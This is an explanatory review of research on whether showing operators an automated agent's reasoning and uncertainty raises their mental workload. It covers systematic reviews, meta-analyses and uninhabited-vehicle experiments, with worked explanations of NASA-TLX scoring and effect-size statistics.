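# Does Agent Transparency Raise Operator Workload? Evidence from Reviews and Experiments

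## Transparency, workload and why one might affect the other

Many operators now supervise machines that work partly on their own. An air traffic controller accepts or rejects a computer's proposal for keeping two aircraft apart, and one soldier may monitor several uncrewed vehicles. Researchers call such a machine an agent, meaning an automated system that senses its surroundings, decides, and then acts or recommends an action with some independence from its operator. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Bhaskara (2017) adds that agents exchange information with people or other agents and pursue goals without waiting for a command. The term covers anything from a thermostat to a system that learns, and many authors use "agent" and "automation" interchangeably.

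The more reliable an agent is, the less likely its operator is to notice when something has gone wrong and to step in effectively. Operators also accept bad advice from agents (misuse) and reject good advice (disuse). Transparency is one proposed remedy for these problems.

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite senses, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) distinguish at the start of their review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Engineers of remotely controlled robots want operators to see *through* the machine, as if they were viewing the distant scene directly. Research on agents mostly uses the other sense, seeing *into* the machine, where the display shows the operator what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. The word has this second meaning from here on.

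Experimenters vary transparency in steps, and many take the steps from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action, Level 2 its reasoning, and Level 3 its projected outcomes and their uncertainty. Each condition usually adds information to what the one below it displayed. In a convoy experiment that Bhaskara describes, the lowest condition gave only a recommendation to change route, the next added the reason (dense fog in the area), and the highest added the age of the fog report. In other experiments, the highest condition added predicted outcomes, a statement of what the agent was unsure about, or both. The information shown under "high transparency" may therefore differ greatly between studies.

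### Workload and its measures

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Performance suffers when a task demands more than that capacity. If added information causes the excess demand, the problem is called information overload.

Nobody can observe workload directly. The best-known way of estimating it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, based on ratings of ten workload-related factors in 16 experiments. People rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. They then go through the 15 possible pairs of aspects and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The overall score is

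W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15,

where r is the rating of an aspect and w is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. Someone who rates mental demand at 80 and picks it all five times gets about 27 points of the total from that aspect alone. Shorter scales exist too. On the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique, operators give a single number from 1 to 10, which makes it practical to ask after every trial.

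Experimenters can also measure workload without relying on what people report. They can add a secondary task, such as watching for targets, and treat worse performance on it as a sign that the main task is using more mental capacity. Eye trackers record how long people look at parts of the display, and longer fixations suggest more processing. Pupils widen with mental effort, although they also respond to light.

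Decision time, from the appearance of a recommendation or event to the operator's response, needs to be treated separately from workload. Slow decisions are a drawback whether or not anyone feels strained. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave participants 25 seconds per decision and scored late answers as wrong. Decision time also doesn't necessarily reflect workload, since a person may take longer because they are reading calmly, or answer quickly because they have stopped checking. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found a moderate positive correlation between decision time and NASA-TLX scores, roughly as one would expect if the two are related but distinct.

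### Two opposing predictions

One prediction is that transparency raises workload, because the operator has to find, read and combine each added reason, forecast or warning using the same limited capacity that the task itself needs. Even the designers of the SAT model accepted, as Bhaskara notes, that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

Transparency could instead lower workload by reducing the work that an opaque agent leaves to its operator. When a recommendation comes without reasons, the operator has to reconstruct them to judge it, collecting the relevant facts from around the screen and holding intermediate results in memory. A display that shows those results directly removes some of this effort. Van de Merwe and colleagues give both arguments and suggest that the balance may depend on display design, among other things, as well as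 the amount of information.

Both arguments can be right about the same display, since it may give the operator more to read but less of the agent's reasoning to reconstruct. The net effect on workload depends partly on what the operator would have done without the display. An operator who would have worked through the agent's reasoning anyway could save a good deal of effort. One who would have accepted the recommendation on trust would not have done that work, so the extra information can only add to their workload, if they read it at all.

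### One mission, worked through

A task from the University of Western Australia lets us count the steps on each side. In the uninhabited vehicle (UV) management task, participants choose which of two crewless vehicles to send to a search area. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) had students do this for 150 missions, with a limit of 30 seconds per mission in the second of two experiments.

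Each vehicle has a score for time to destination, discoverability (how easily others could detect it) and fuel consumption, and lower scores are better. These three capabilities have percentage weightings that change between missions. With weightings of 80/10/10, the vehicle with the better score on the first capability wins. With 40/40/20, a vehicle has to be better on at least two of the three capabilities to win, so comparing one capability is not enough.

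Four symbols on the map mark environmental factors, such as rain or traffic, which change a vehicle's scores only if they lie on its path. A letter beside each symbol shows which capability it affects, and a signed number shows the size of the effect. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and it is right on 80% of missions. Participants know that it is highly reliable but imperfect, and they either agree with Plan A or choose Plan B.

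The scores below are invented, but they follow the rules of the task. Two of the four factors lie on a path.

| Capability | Weighting | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Relevant factor | Better vehicle after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 40% | 30 | 42 | +14 for vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 (42 against 44) |
| Discoverability | 40% | 20 | 28 | −3 for vehicle 2 | Vehicle 1 (20 against 25) |
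| Fuel consumption | 20% | 60 | 50 | None | Vehicle 2 (50 against 60) |

Vehicle 2 is better on capabilities worth 60% and is the correct choice. Without the +14 it would have lost, 20 to 80.

Under low transparency, participants see the map with the original scores, written alerts about the factors, the recommendation, and a table in which taller rows mark heavier weightings. An operator who wants to verify Plan A must then:

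- find the two symbols that lie on a path and ignore the other two;
- work out which capability each one affects, for which vehicle, and by how much;
- calculate the adjusted scores, 44 and 25, and remember them, since they appear nowhere on the screen;
- compare the vehicles on all three capabilities;
- add up the weightings that each vehicle has won and see whether Plan A comes out ahead.

At high transparency, the display does most of that arithmetic for the operator. The table now labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each capability, and three bar graphs show the Recommender's scores. Above each bar, a symbol marks every factor the Recommender included, along with the number it added or subtracted. A green outline marks the better vehicle. The operator has to read six bars and the symbols, numbers and labels around them, but no longer has to calculate the scores.

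The graphs come from the same fallible system as the advice. When the Recommender is wrong, it has missed a relevant factor or miscalculated its effect, and the graphs contain the same mistake. Suppose it adds 10 to vehicle 1's travel time instead of 14, an example from Gegoff and colleagues. The bar for vehicle 1 then shows 40, which beats 42, so the green outline moves to vehicle 1, which becomes Plan A with an apparent lead of 80 to 20. To catch the error, the operator has to match the symbols above the bars with those on the map, see a 10 where the map has a 14, redo that sum and recount the weightings. To catch a missed factor, the operator has to notice that a symbol on the map's path is absent from the graph.

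An operator who finds a mistake also has to work out whether it matters. On a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the experimenters planted errors too small to make Plan A wrong, so that participants could not just switch to Plan B at the first discrepancy.

With high transparency, a careful operator compares two parts of the screen instead of doing a calculation, and occasionally has to make a correction. That could well be easier. An operator who trusts the green outlines does even less work but gets this mission wrong. Workload may be highest for an operator who still works everything out from the map and then goes through the graphs as well.

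Extra detail can also make checking easier. Gegoff and colleagues compared high transparency with a medium version in which the bars showed only the final scores. An operator who sees only a final score of 40 has to redo the addition to discover that it is wrong, while one who also sees the +10 can find the error by glancing at the map.

Task details vary between studies, and some of the differences are relevant to workload. In that experiment, the Recommender was correct 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others, and the time limit was 60 seconds. In the 2024 experiment with the 25-second limit, reliability was 75%. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, withheld the recommendation in half of the missions, so participants had to make their own decisions using the same graphs. They expected that this might take more time or raise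 workload, because people would have more to process without advice.

### Counting studies and pooling them

No single experiment can decide between the predictions, so much depends on how reviewers select and combine studies. In a systematic review, they find and select studies by rules fixed in advance, which makes it harder to favour convenient results. Van de Merwe and colleagues retrieved 1,714 records from databases, removed 139 duplicates, read 59 papers in full and kept 17.

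Vote counting, the simplest method, involves tallying how many studies found a significant rise, a significant fall or no difference. Van de Merwe and colleagues use arrows to show the direction of each finding, which makes the results easy to tally. Some of the papers reported too few statistics for the reviewers to make a more rigorous quantitative comparison. Vote counting gives every study one vote, even though samples in this set ranged from 10 to 176 people and small studies often miss real effects. If transparency raised workload by 0.3 of a standard deviation, an experiment with 20 people in each of two groups would detect it only about 15% of the time. Ten such experiments would typically produce one or two votes for a rise and eight or nine for no difference.

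A meta-analysis pools the sizes of the effects instead. For each study the analyst computes an effect size, commonly

d = (mean under high transparency − mean under low transparency) / standard deviation,

and averages these values, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Pooling the ten imaginary experiments would raise the chance of detecting the effect to about 85%. A common choice of weight is the inverse of each estimate's variance, and a random-effects model also allows for the true effect to differ between studies. Tatasciore and colleagues used both in the 2025 paper to combine their group's UV experiments. Averages can mislead in their own way, though. If transparency raises workload with one display and lowers it with another, the pooled d may sit close to zero and describe neither.

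## The case that transparency costs little, from reviews of experiments

Several research groups have looked for the extra workload that the first prediction implies, and most have not found it. They infer that designers can get better decisions by showing operators an agent's reasons, with little or no increase in the operators' workload.

Van de Merwe and colleagues use the term "free lunch" for the possibility that transparency helps operators catch an agent's failures without adding back the work that automation saves. Many ways of helping operators notice failures do add back some of that work. Having operators do part of the task by hand, for example, may keep them alert but also gives them more to do. A large rise in workload from transparency would rule out a free lunch, because operators would lose some of the relief that justified the automation.

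The position doesn't require transparency to reduce workload. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two experiments with displays based on the SAT model, concludes only that the benefits of greater transparency need not come with higher workload. A poor display could still raise it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues went further and claimed that transparency improved performance "without additional costs". They contrasted this with earlier research, in which better performance had come with greater workload and longer response times.

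The argument is most persuasive when researchers measure accuracy and effort in the same people. If operators decide better under transparency because they work harder, their NASA-TLX scores should rise, and if they do so because they spend longer on the display, their response times should rise. If accuracy improves but neither measure changes, the display has probably reduced the amount of reasoning operators have to do, as the bar graphs in the UV task do by sparing them the arithmetic.

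### Better decisions at the same workload

The experiment by Mercado and colleagues fits that description well. Each participant played an operator directing air, ground and sea vehicles in defence of a base. Before a mission, participants tracked the vehicles' positions and status and received four intelligence messages, such as patrol reports or notes from the commander, only two of which were relevant. Once the mission objective arrived, an agent recommended Plan A, sometimes wrongly, and offered Plan B as its second choice. To choose between them, participants had to weigh the speed, coverage and capabilities of each plan's vehicles against what the commander wanted.

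Every participant worked with all three levels of transparency, so each served as their own baseline. This makes the comparison more sensitive than one between separate groups, because people differ a good deal in how they use a rating scale. The lowest level showed only the basic plan, such as which boat would search which sector. The medium level added the agent's reasons in a text box and in a sprocket-shaped graphic, whose wedges varied in size and colour with the importance of each factor. The high level also showed the agent's uncertainty by making part of the sprocket and the vehicle's icon see-through and by adding text, such as a note that fog could affect speed in ways the agent couldn't predict.

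Bhaskara reports the accuracy rates for the two fuller displays and the gains between levels. Subtracting the gains from those rates gives the rates for the basic display.

| Transparency | Information on display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Medium | Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| High | Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

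Participants rejected wrong recommendations only slightly more than half the time with the basic display, and about four in five times with the fullest one. The reasons accounted for most of the increase in acceptance of good advice, and the last two points of that increase were not statistically significant. Uncertainty information mattered more for bad advice. Bhaskara suggests that it encouraged participants to question the agent.

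NASA-TLX scores and response times did not differ between the three transparency levels. Mercado and colleagues also found no differences in several eye-tracking measures, including how long participants' eyes rested on parts of the display. Participants rated both fuller displays as more usable than the basic one, so they probably didn't find the extra material a nuisance.

The reasons in this task were easier to use than they would often be in practice, because the information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. Participants could trust the reasons and concentrate on whether the plan followed from them. In the University of Western Australia task, by contrast, a faulty recommendation comes with faulty graphs, so a careful operator has to check the graphs as well. The result from Mercado and colleagues is strong evidence that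 people can use accurate explanations without feeling more strained, but weaker evidence that the same is true of explanations they need to verify.

### The reviews of 2017 and 2020

Bhaskara's 2017 report covered this experiment and four others. Three of the five measured workload, all with NASA-TLX ratings, and none of the three detected a difference. The three were Mercado and colleagues' experiment, a 2016 study by Selkowitz and colleagues in which people monitored a robotic member of an infantry squad, and the convoy experiment with the fog report, which Wright and colleagues ran the same year.

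Both additions strengthen the case somewhat. Selkowitz and colleagues used four levels of transparency, the highest of which combined the robot's reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty, so their participants had more to take in than Mercado and colleagues' did. In the convoy experiment, participants chose routes while they answered messages from command and watched for threats. Their overall workload ratings stayed about the same, although the extra text might have been expected to burden people with so much else to do.

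Response times followed a similar pattern. Mercado and colleagues found no change, nor did Wright and colleagues in the convoy task. The exception was an earlier study, from 2015, in which Wright and colleagues had participants guide a team of soldiers between checkpoints. In the second of its two experiments, people spent longer at each checkpoint once the display included the agent's reasons. The fifth research effort, an early report by Stowers and colleagues on another interface for commanding mixed teams of vehicles, added nothing to Bhaskara's findings on workload or response time.

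Bhaskara concluded that transparency did not appear to affect workload or response time, but she didn't recommend showing operators as much information as possible. In the convoy task, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave its reason for a change of route. When it also gave the age of the report, most of that improvement disappeared. In the second checkpoint experiment, participants used more fuel when they could see the agent's predictions as well as its reasons. Bhaskara took such results as a sign that too much information can overwhelm people. Workload ratings in the convoy task didn't rise with the extra information, so a designer looking only at NASA-TLX scores would have had no reason to prefer the shorter message.

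Two reviews from 2020 gave less support to the view that transparency does not raise workload. In *Agent Transparency: A Review of Current Theory and Evidence*, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft examined five experiments. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, they saw emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, but also that it might raise workload, as pupil diameter indicated in one study. The 2017 report had found no apparent effect on workload, and this physiological measure prompted the shift to a possible one. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft also found no consistent relationship between the amount of transparency and performance, and thought that the context and the type of information might matter more.

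In the other review, *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020) compare four models of what automation should disclose. They too considered five experiments, and judged the attempts to validate the models largely incomplete or inconclusive, partly because researchers had interpreted the levels of the SAT model differently. Even experiments with the same model and similar settings produced conflicting workload results. Their review therefore gives little support to the claim that transparency doesn't raise workload, but it isn't evidence that transparency does raise it. Rajabiyazdi later decided that narrative reviews had too many shortcomings and, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, statistically pooled the effects on task performance.

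### Seventeen studies, by what the operator had to do

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more broadly, without limiting themselves to one model of transparency. They covered peer-reviewed research from January 2000 to 5 January 2021 in Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science. They included only experiments that compared degrees of transparency in a safety-critical field and measured workload, performance or situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The oldest of the 17 studies dates from 2014. Nine (53%) are military, and the rest come from driving, civil aviation, civil defence, nuclear power and robotics. Eight of the 17 used the SAT model.

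Only two studies showed higher workload, one with people supervising a robot on a track and one with people monitoring a robotic squad member. The other studies with workload results showed no change or a decrease, with four papers reporting a decrease. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency is a promising way to improve performance and situation awareness without adding workload, if the display is well designed.

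Small samples could account for many of the null results, but the falls in workload are harder to explain this way. If transparency always raised workload by 0.3 of a standard deviation, fewer than 1 in 100 experiments with 20 people per group would show a significant fall, yet 4 of these 17 papers report one. Transparency is therefore unlikely to raise workload by that much in every task and with every display. It could still raise workload in some settings and lower it in others, and van de Merwe and colleagues looked for such a pattern by sorting the studies by the operator's role.

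#### Answering proposals

In six studies, participants judged an agent's proposals, as they did in Mercado and colleagues' study. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base-defence task, and Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used a version of the Recommender task. Roth and colleagues had participants look for broken constraints in plans for a joint mission of helicopters and uncrewed aircraft. Göritzlehner and colleagues had participants act as air traffic controllers and accept or reject advice, and Sadler and colleagues asked airline pilots to check the diversion sites an automated planner proposed for aircraft.

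This group offers the most consistent support for the position. None of the researchers found a change in workload, whether they measured it with rating scales, secondary tasks or eye trackers. Three teams found that participants became better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, while a fourth found no effect. Göritzlehner and colleagues also found that aircraft came too close together less often.

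The evidence on response times is less clear. Stowers and colleagues found slower responses, Mercado and colleagues found no difference, and two other teams found faster responses. These mixed results would make sense if explanations take time to read but also save time searching for relevant facts. Roth and colleagues, who found faster responses, used a task that consisted largely of such searching. The base-defence tasks may have required less searching, so explanations would have saved less time.

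Sadler and colleagues found that pilots verified the proposed diversions less when they had more transparency, and there are two possible explanations. The display may have already contained what the pilots needed, which saved them unnecessary checks, as the free-lunch argument predicts. Or the pilots may have trusted a well-explained plan without examining it. A low workload score would be consistent with either explanation. The evidence on situation awareness in this group of studies can't show which is right, because only Roth and colleagues measured it, and their results were mixed. Participants did better on factual questions about the situation, but a questionnaire on their own awareness showed no improvement.

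#### Supervising

Five papers cover operators who monitor an agent, respond to events and take over when necessary. Transparency sometimes reduced these operators' workload. This is consistent with the claim that transparency doesn't raise workload, though the claim would hold without any reduction.

In two papers, from 2014 and 2015, T. Chen, Campbell and colleagues reported that transparency lowered NASA-TLX workload scores among participants supervising several uncrewed aircraft. Participants steered the aircraft away from hazards by hand and marked items of interest in a search area. In the more transparent conditions, the display showed an aircraft's past, present and projected flight path, or a message about what the aircraft could still do for itself. One message was a request for the operator to control altitude and speed, with an explanation that the aircraft could follow its own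 path. Participants in these conditions also had better situation awareness, began evasive manoeuvres sooner and found more items.

The message shows how additional information can leave people with less to do. An operator who takes over the aircraft knows straight away that two functions need attention and a third doesn't, instead of having to find out which functions still work or fly the whole aircraft. Explaining why an agent prefers Plan A is a rather different kind of transparency, so the fall in workload may not carry over to such explanations.

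Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found the other reductions in workload, in two of three experiments with licensed nuclear control room crews. The evidence for reduced workload under supervision thus comes from only two research teams, one of which used much the same task in both its papers. The robot study by Guznov and colleagues showed higher workload. In the third nuclear experiment, workload didn't change, but operators verified less information and detected fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the overall relationship as moderately positive. That seems fair for such a small set of studies, but one or two new experiments could change it.

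#### Only monitoring

In the remaining six studies, participants watched an agent but could not intervene. Selkowitz and colleagues (2015, 2017) and Wright and colleagues (2020) used the robotic squad member. Two teams had participants sit in self-driving vehicles, and Panganiban and colleagues had participants fly with an automated wingman that dealt with enemy missiles.

Van de Merwe and colleagues found no clear relationship between transparency and workload for operators who only monitor, so their conclusion that transparency adds no workload applies only to operators who answer proposals or supervise.

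Only one of the six, a squad-member study, measured workload, situation awareness and performance together, and it showed no effect on any of them. Performance data are scarce because participants had little to do, apart from watching for targets in the squad-member studies. This gap is serious because people who make no decisions may never have tried to work out the agent's reasons, in which case a display could save them little effort.

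In this group, workload fell only in the wingman experiment. Participants felt less strain when the wingman communicated that it intended to support them and correct their errors. Such a message probably makes people's own task seem easier because they know their mistakes will be covered. It reveals little about how the agent reasons, so I think it is weak evidence on whether explanations add to workload.

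#### All three measures together

The five studies that measured workload, situation awareness and performance in the same experiment most directly test the claim that transparency helps operators without raising their workload. Three of them broadly support it. In the studies by T. Chen and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues, and in the first two nuclear experiments, responses were faster or performance was better, while workload stayed level or fell. Situation awareness improved or stayed the same, depending partly on how it was measured. Guznov and colleagues found higher workload and no benefit, and there was no effect in either direction in the squad-member study.

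Three of the five studies support this case, which is encouraging, but they have little in common. One concerns aircraft that describe their remaining abilities, another plans with broken constraints, and the third indicators beside the components of a power plant. They show that transparency can help operators without raising their workload in several kinds of work, but not how often a designer should expect that result.

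### How much the reviews overlap

The four reviews, published within five years, share experiments, research programmes and people, so they are not four separate checks on the same question. The two reviews from 2020 each considered five experiments, two of which appeared in both. The table compares Bhaskara's 2017 set with the 17 studies of van de Merwe and colleagues.

| Line of research | Bhaskara, 2017 | Van de Merwe and colleagues, 2022 | Overlap |
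|---|---|---|---|
| Base defence with two recommended plans | Mercado and colleagues, 2016 | Mercado and colleagues, 2016 | Same experiment |
| Later interface for mixed vehicle teams | Stowers and colleagues, 2016 | Stowers and colleagues, 2020 | Same programme |
| Robotic squad member | Selkowitz and colleagues, 2016 | Selkowitz and colleagues, 2015 and 2017; Wright and colleagues, 2020 | Same programme |
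| Convoy | Wright and colleagues, 2016 | None | None |
| Soldier team and checkpoints | Wright and colleagues, 2015 | None | None |
| Other work | None | 12 further studies | None |

Only one publication appears in both sets, but three of Bhaskara's five lines of research do. The table also doesn't show that Jessie Chen, lead author of the paper that proposed the SAT model, co-authored all the studies in Bhaskara's report and six of the later 17. Researchers who work together tend to share software, tasks and ideas about what a good display looks like. If their displays happened to be unusually easy to read, the null results on workload would agree for that reason, and each new review would repeat the agreement.

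Two of the reviewers had also worked on the experiments. Bhaskara led one of the 17 studies, and Jamieson co-wrote another. This is another reason not to treat each review as an independent opinion, though such overlap is not improper in a small field.

The overlap affects the null results more than the findings of lower workload. All three null results in Bhaskara's report come from Jessie Chen's collaborations, whereas the four papers that reported lower workload come from other teams and would still need explaining if her programme were discounted entirely. The checkpoint study, which found slower responses, is also missing from the later review, so its result is separate from the slower responses that Stowers and colleagues found.

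More recent support comes from van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. In one experiment, 34 navigators worked with a system that steers ships away from collisions. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. Among the 17 earlier studies, only the nuclear experiments had put professionals in a supervisory role.

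## How large the effect is when results are pooled

The tallies in the reviews show how often researchers detected a change in workload, but not how large the changes were. A designer might accept a two-point rise on a 100-point scale in exchange for better decisions, but refuse a twenty-point rise. Pooled estimates could settle how large the effect is, but they are easier to find for accuracy and trust than for workload, and the clearest one for workload comes from a single laboratory.

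### A meta-analysis of 81 studies

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) covers many more studies than the reviews do. Rajabiyazdi (2023) gives the number as 81 in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a set of slides comparing the meta-analysis with her own work. The meta-analysis pools experiments that introduced transparency with experiments that increased it, so one effect size may compare an unexplained recommendation with an explained one, while another compares a short explanation with a longer one.

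They also included several forms of transparency. Some displays showed the raw data behind the advice, others showed a confidence level for the automation's judgement, and some participants received instructions on how the algorithm worked. These forms may not affect workload in the same way, because raw data take attention during the task, while people can read instructions before they start.

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis that Wickens co-supervised, gives the main results as effect sizes. "Dependence" here means how often people use the automation when it is available.

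| Outcome | Overall effect of more transparency | Routine tasks | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |

An effect of −0.99 on errors is large. If error rates follow a bell curve with the same spread under both displays, about 84% of people with the fuller display would make fewer errors than the average person with the sparser one. The benefit was less than half as large when the automation failed. The overall figure is very close to the figure for routine tasks. If it is a simple weighted average of the routine and failure figures, routine tasks account for about 95% of the weight, so the overall figure mostly reflects performance when the automation works.

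Operators also worked faster. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes the pooled benefit to speed as medium, which by convention means about half a standard deviation. This counts against the simplest version of the first prediction, that extra information always slows operators down because they have to read it.

There is much less evidence on workload. Rajabiyazdi lists workload among the outcomes that Sargent and colleagues covered, but calls their statistical claims partial. Neither Short nor *Transparent systems, opaque results* gives a pooled effect for workload, or confidence intervals for any of the effects they describe. Other researchers cite the meta-analysis, together with the narrative reviews, for the claim that transparency can improve accuracy without taking more time or raising workload. That claim is too general to show whether workload rises slightly, stays the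 same or falls.

The rise in dependence makes any result on workload harder to interpret. As with the pilots in Sadler and colleagues' study, a fall in workload could mean that checking became easier or that people checked less, and pooling the scores doesn't separate the two.

### Six experiments on the uninhabited vehicle task

Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) report a pooled result for workload. They ran two new experiments on whether operators should choose the level of transparency themselves, and neither clearly reproduced the accuracy gains from the group's earlier work. So they combined the comparisons between low and high transparency from these two experiments with those from four earlier ones. The new experiments had 73 and 88 participants, but they don't give a total for all six.

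The accuracy analysis uses all six experiments, while the decision time and workload analyses use five each. The researchers excluded one experiment from the decision time analysis because it had manipulated decision time itself, as Tatasciore and Loft did in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024) by setting limits of 25 or 12 seconds. They excluded one of the new experiments from the workload analysis because its participants had switched between low and high transparency from mission to mission and then given a single workload rating for both.

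On average, high transparency lowered perceived workload and made correct decisions faster. Participants also trusted the Recommender more and found it more usable. Tatasciore and colleagues plot the size of each effect with its 95% confidence interval, but in the text they state only its direction and significance. In the paper's second new experiment, correct decisions were faster by 0.27 of a standard deviation, and the group planned its sample sizes around an accuracy effect of 0.43 from its previous studies. Both are small to medium effects, well below the 0.99 for errors in the larger meta-analysis.

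That comparison is only rough, because d can mean different things. Participants in the two new experiments used both displays, and the group divided the average change by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. The 0.27 for decision time, for instance, is the t statistic of 2.53 divided by the square root of 88. When the two groups in an experiment consist of different people, the divisor is the spread of the scores themselves. The two versions are related by

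d (same people) = d (separate groups) / √(2(1 − r)),

where r is the correlation between a person's scores under the two displays. At r = 0.5 they are equal. At r = 0.8, a difference of 0.30 by the second method becomes 0.47 by the first, although the display has changed people's scores by exactly the same amount. A meta-analyst has to convert all the effects to one version before averaging them.

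The second new experiment also shows what vote counting can miss. Participants' ability to tell good advice from bad did not differ significantly across the three conditions (p = 0.07), but the confidence interval for the difference between high and low transparency excluded zero. A reviewer who counted votes would record "no difference" for both this result and the workload result (p = 0.050).

#### More agreement, and somewhat better judgement

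The pooled accuracy results help in interpreting the fall in workload. High transparency led participants to accept good advice more often, but not to reject bad advice more often. It also made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good advice from bad, called sensitivity, from the general tendency to say yes. If H is the share of good advice a person accepts, F is the share of bad advice they accept, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, then

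d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling good advice from bad, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree with advice. Suppose an operator accepts 88% of good advice with the sparse display and 92% with the full one, and accepts 30% of bad advice with both. Then d′ rises from 1.70 to 1.93, and c moves from −0.33 to −0.44. Tatasciore and colleagues report this pattern, in which d′ and the tendency to agree both increase.

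The graphs probably did help participants judge the advice, because if they had only started to agree more often, they would have accepted more bad advice too, and sensitivity wouldn't have improved. Some of the fall in workload could still come from lighter checking. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) found that people in a similar vehicle task verified the advice less when transparency was higher, though accuracy and workload didn't change.

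#### One laboratory, one task

Pooling the six experiments makes the estimate more precise but doesn't extend it to other situations. Participants in all six did the same or a very similar task, and the random-effects model uses only the differences among these experiments. It therefore can't be used to estimate how much the effect would differ in a control room, or with a display that gave explanations in sentences. The confidence interval is best read as applying to further experiments of the same kind.

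The display may account for much of the result. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions and lower workload in their study to icons and graphs, and note that most other researchers had used text, which may give operators more to process. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) report that transparency improved every outcome they measured, unlike in the vast majority of studies in earlier reviews. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) again found benefits for accuracy, decision time and workload in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*. There is now little reason to doubt that this sort of display makes this task easier for students, but a first success with a different task would add more to the general case than another success with this one.

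Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that real vehicle operators handle more complex information than the participants did and do several things at once. The participants were also novices who were still improving when the experiments ended, and experts might use the display differently.

Researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished, which makes pooled effects look larger than they are. Tatasciore and colleagues included both of their own disappointing experiments, which makes their analysis more trustworthy in this respect than a typical meta-analysis. They argue that any such analysis should cover all the results, not just the positive ones.

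### When an average near zero is misleading

Combining studies from many laboratories would cover more kinds of work, but the average might be hard to interpret. In a hypothetical set of ten experiments on workload, each with a standard error of 0.15, five teams explain the agent's reasons in paragraphs and find that workload rises by 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 of a standard deviation. The other five draw the reasons as graphs and find that workload falls by the same amounts. The pooled mean is zero, even though all ten results are statistically significant.

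The 95% confidence interval for that mean runs from about −0.26 to +0.26. A text display would raise workload by about 0.4 and a graphical one would lower it by as much, so someone who saw only the mean and its interval might wrongly conclude that transparency has little effect on workload.

Statisticians call this variation in the true effect "heterogeneity." Estimates also vary by chance because every experiment samples different people, so analysts first estimate how much variation chance would produce. If the true effect were zero in every experiment, nearly all of the ten estimates should lie within 0.3 of zero, but none is closer than that. The standard deviation of the true effects, written τ, is about 0.40, and chance accounts for only about 12% of the observed variation. It is then sensible to look for the cause of the difference and report the two groups separately.

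Van de Merwe and colleagues found both rises and falls in workload among their 17 studies. Effects can also differ between people who use the same display. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) describes an experiment in which transparency helped participants with better control of their attention use automation more accurately, but did not help the others. If workload follows a similar pattern, an average over all participants could hide a rise among the operators who struggle most with extra information.

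### What ten studies predict for the next one

Rajabiyazdi started with heterogeneity, asking on one slide whether researchers were comparing "apples to bananas". Before pooling results, she sorted the experiments by what the researchers had changed. She included only randomised controlled trials in which the researchers disclosed information about the automation and measured human performance. She found 46 eligible experiments from 660 articles on the subject and 629 more in reference lists.

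She then grouped the experiments by whether they disclosed one, two, or more than two additional types of information. Experiments that added only one type could still start from different displays. One team might add an explanation to a display that showed only the automation's status, while another added it to a display that already contained several kinds of information.

The analysis Rajabiyazdi presents in detail covers ten studies. She calculated the effect size d and its variance for each study from the experimental design, sample size and F statistic, then averaged the effect sizes under a random-effects model. She concluded that one can't say transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies.

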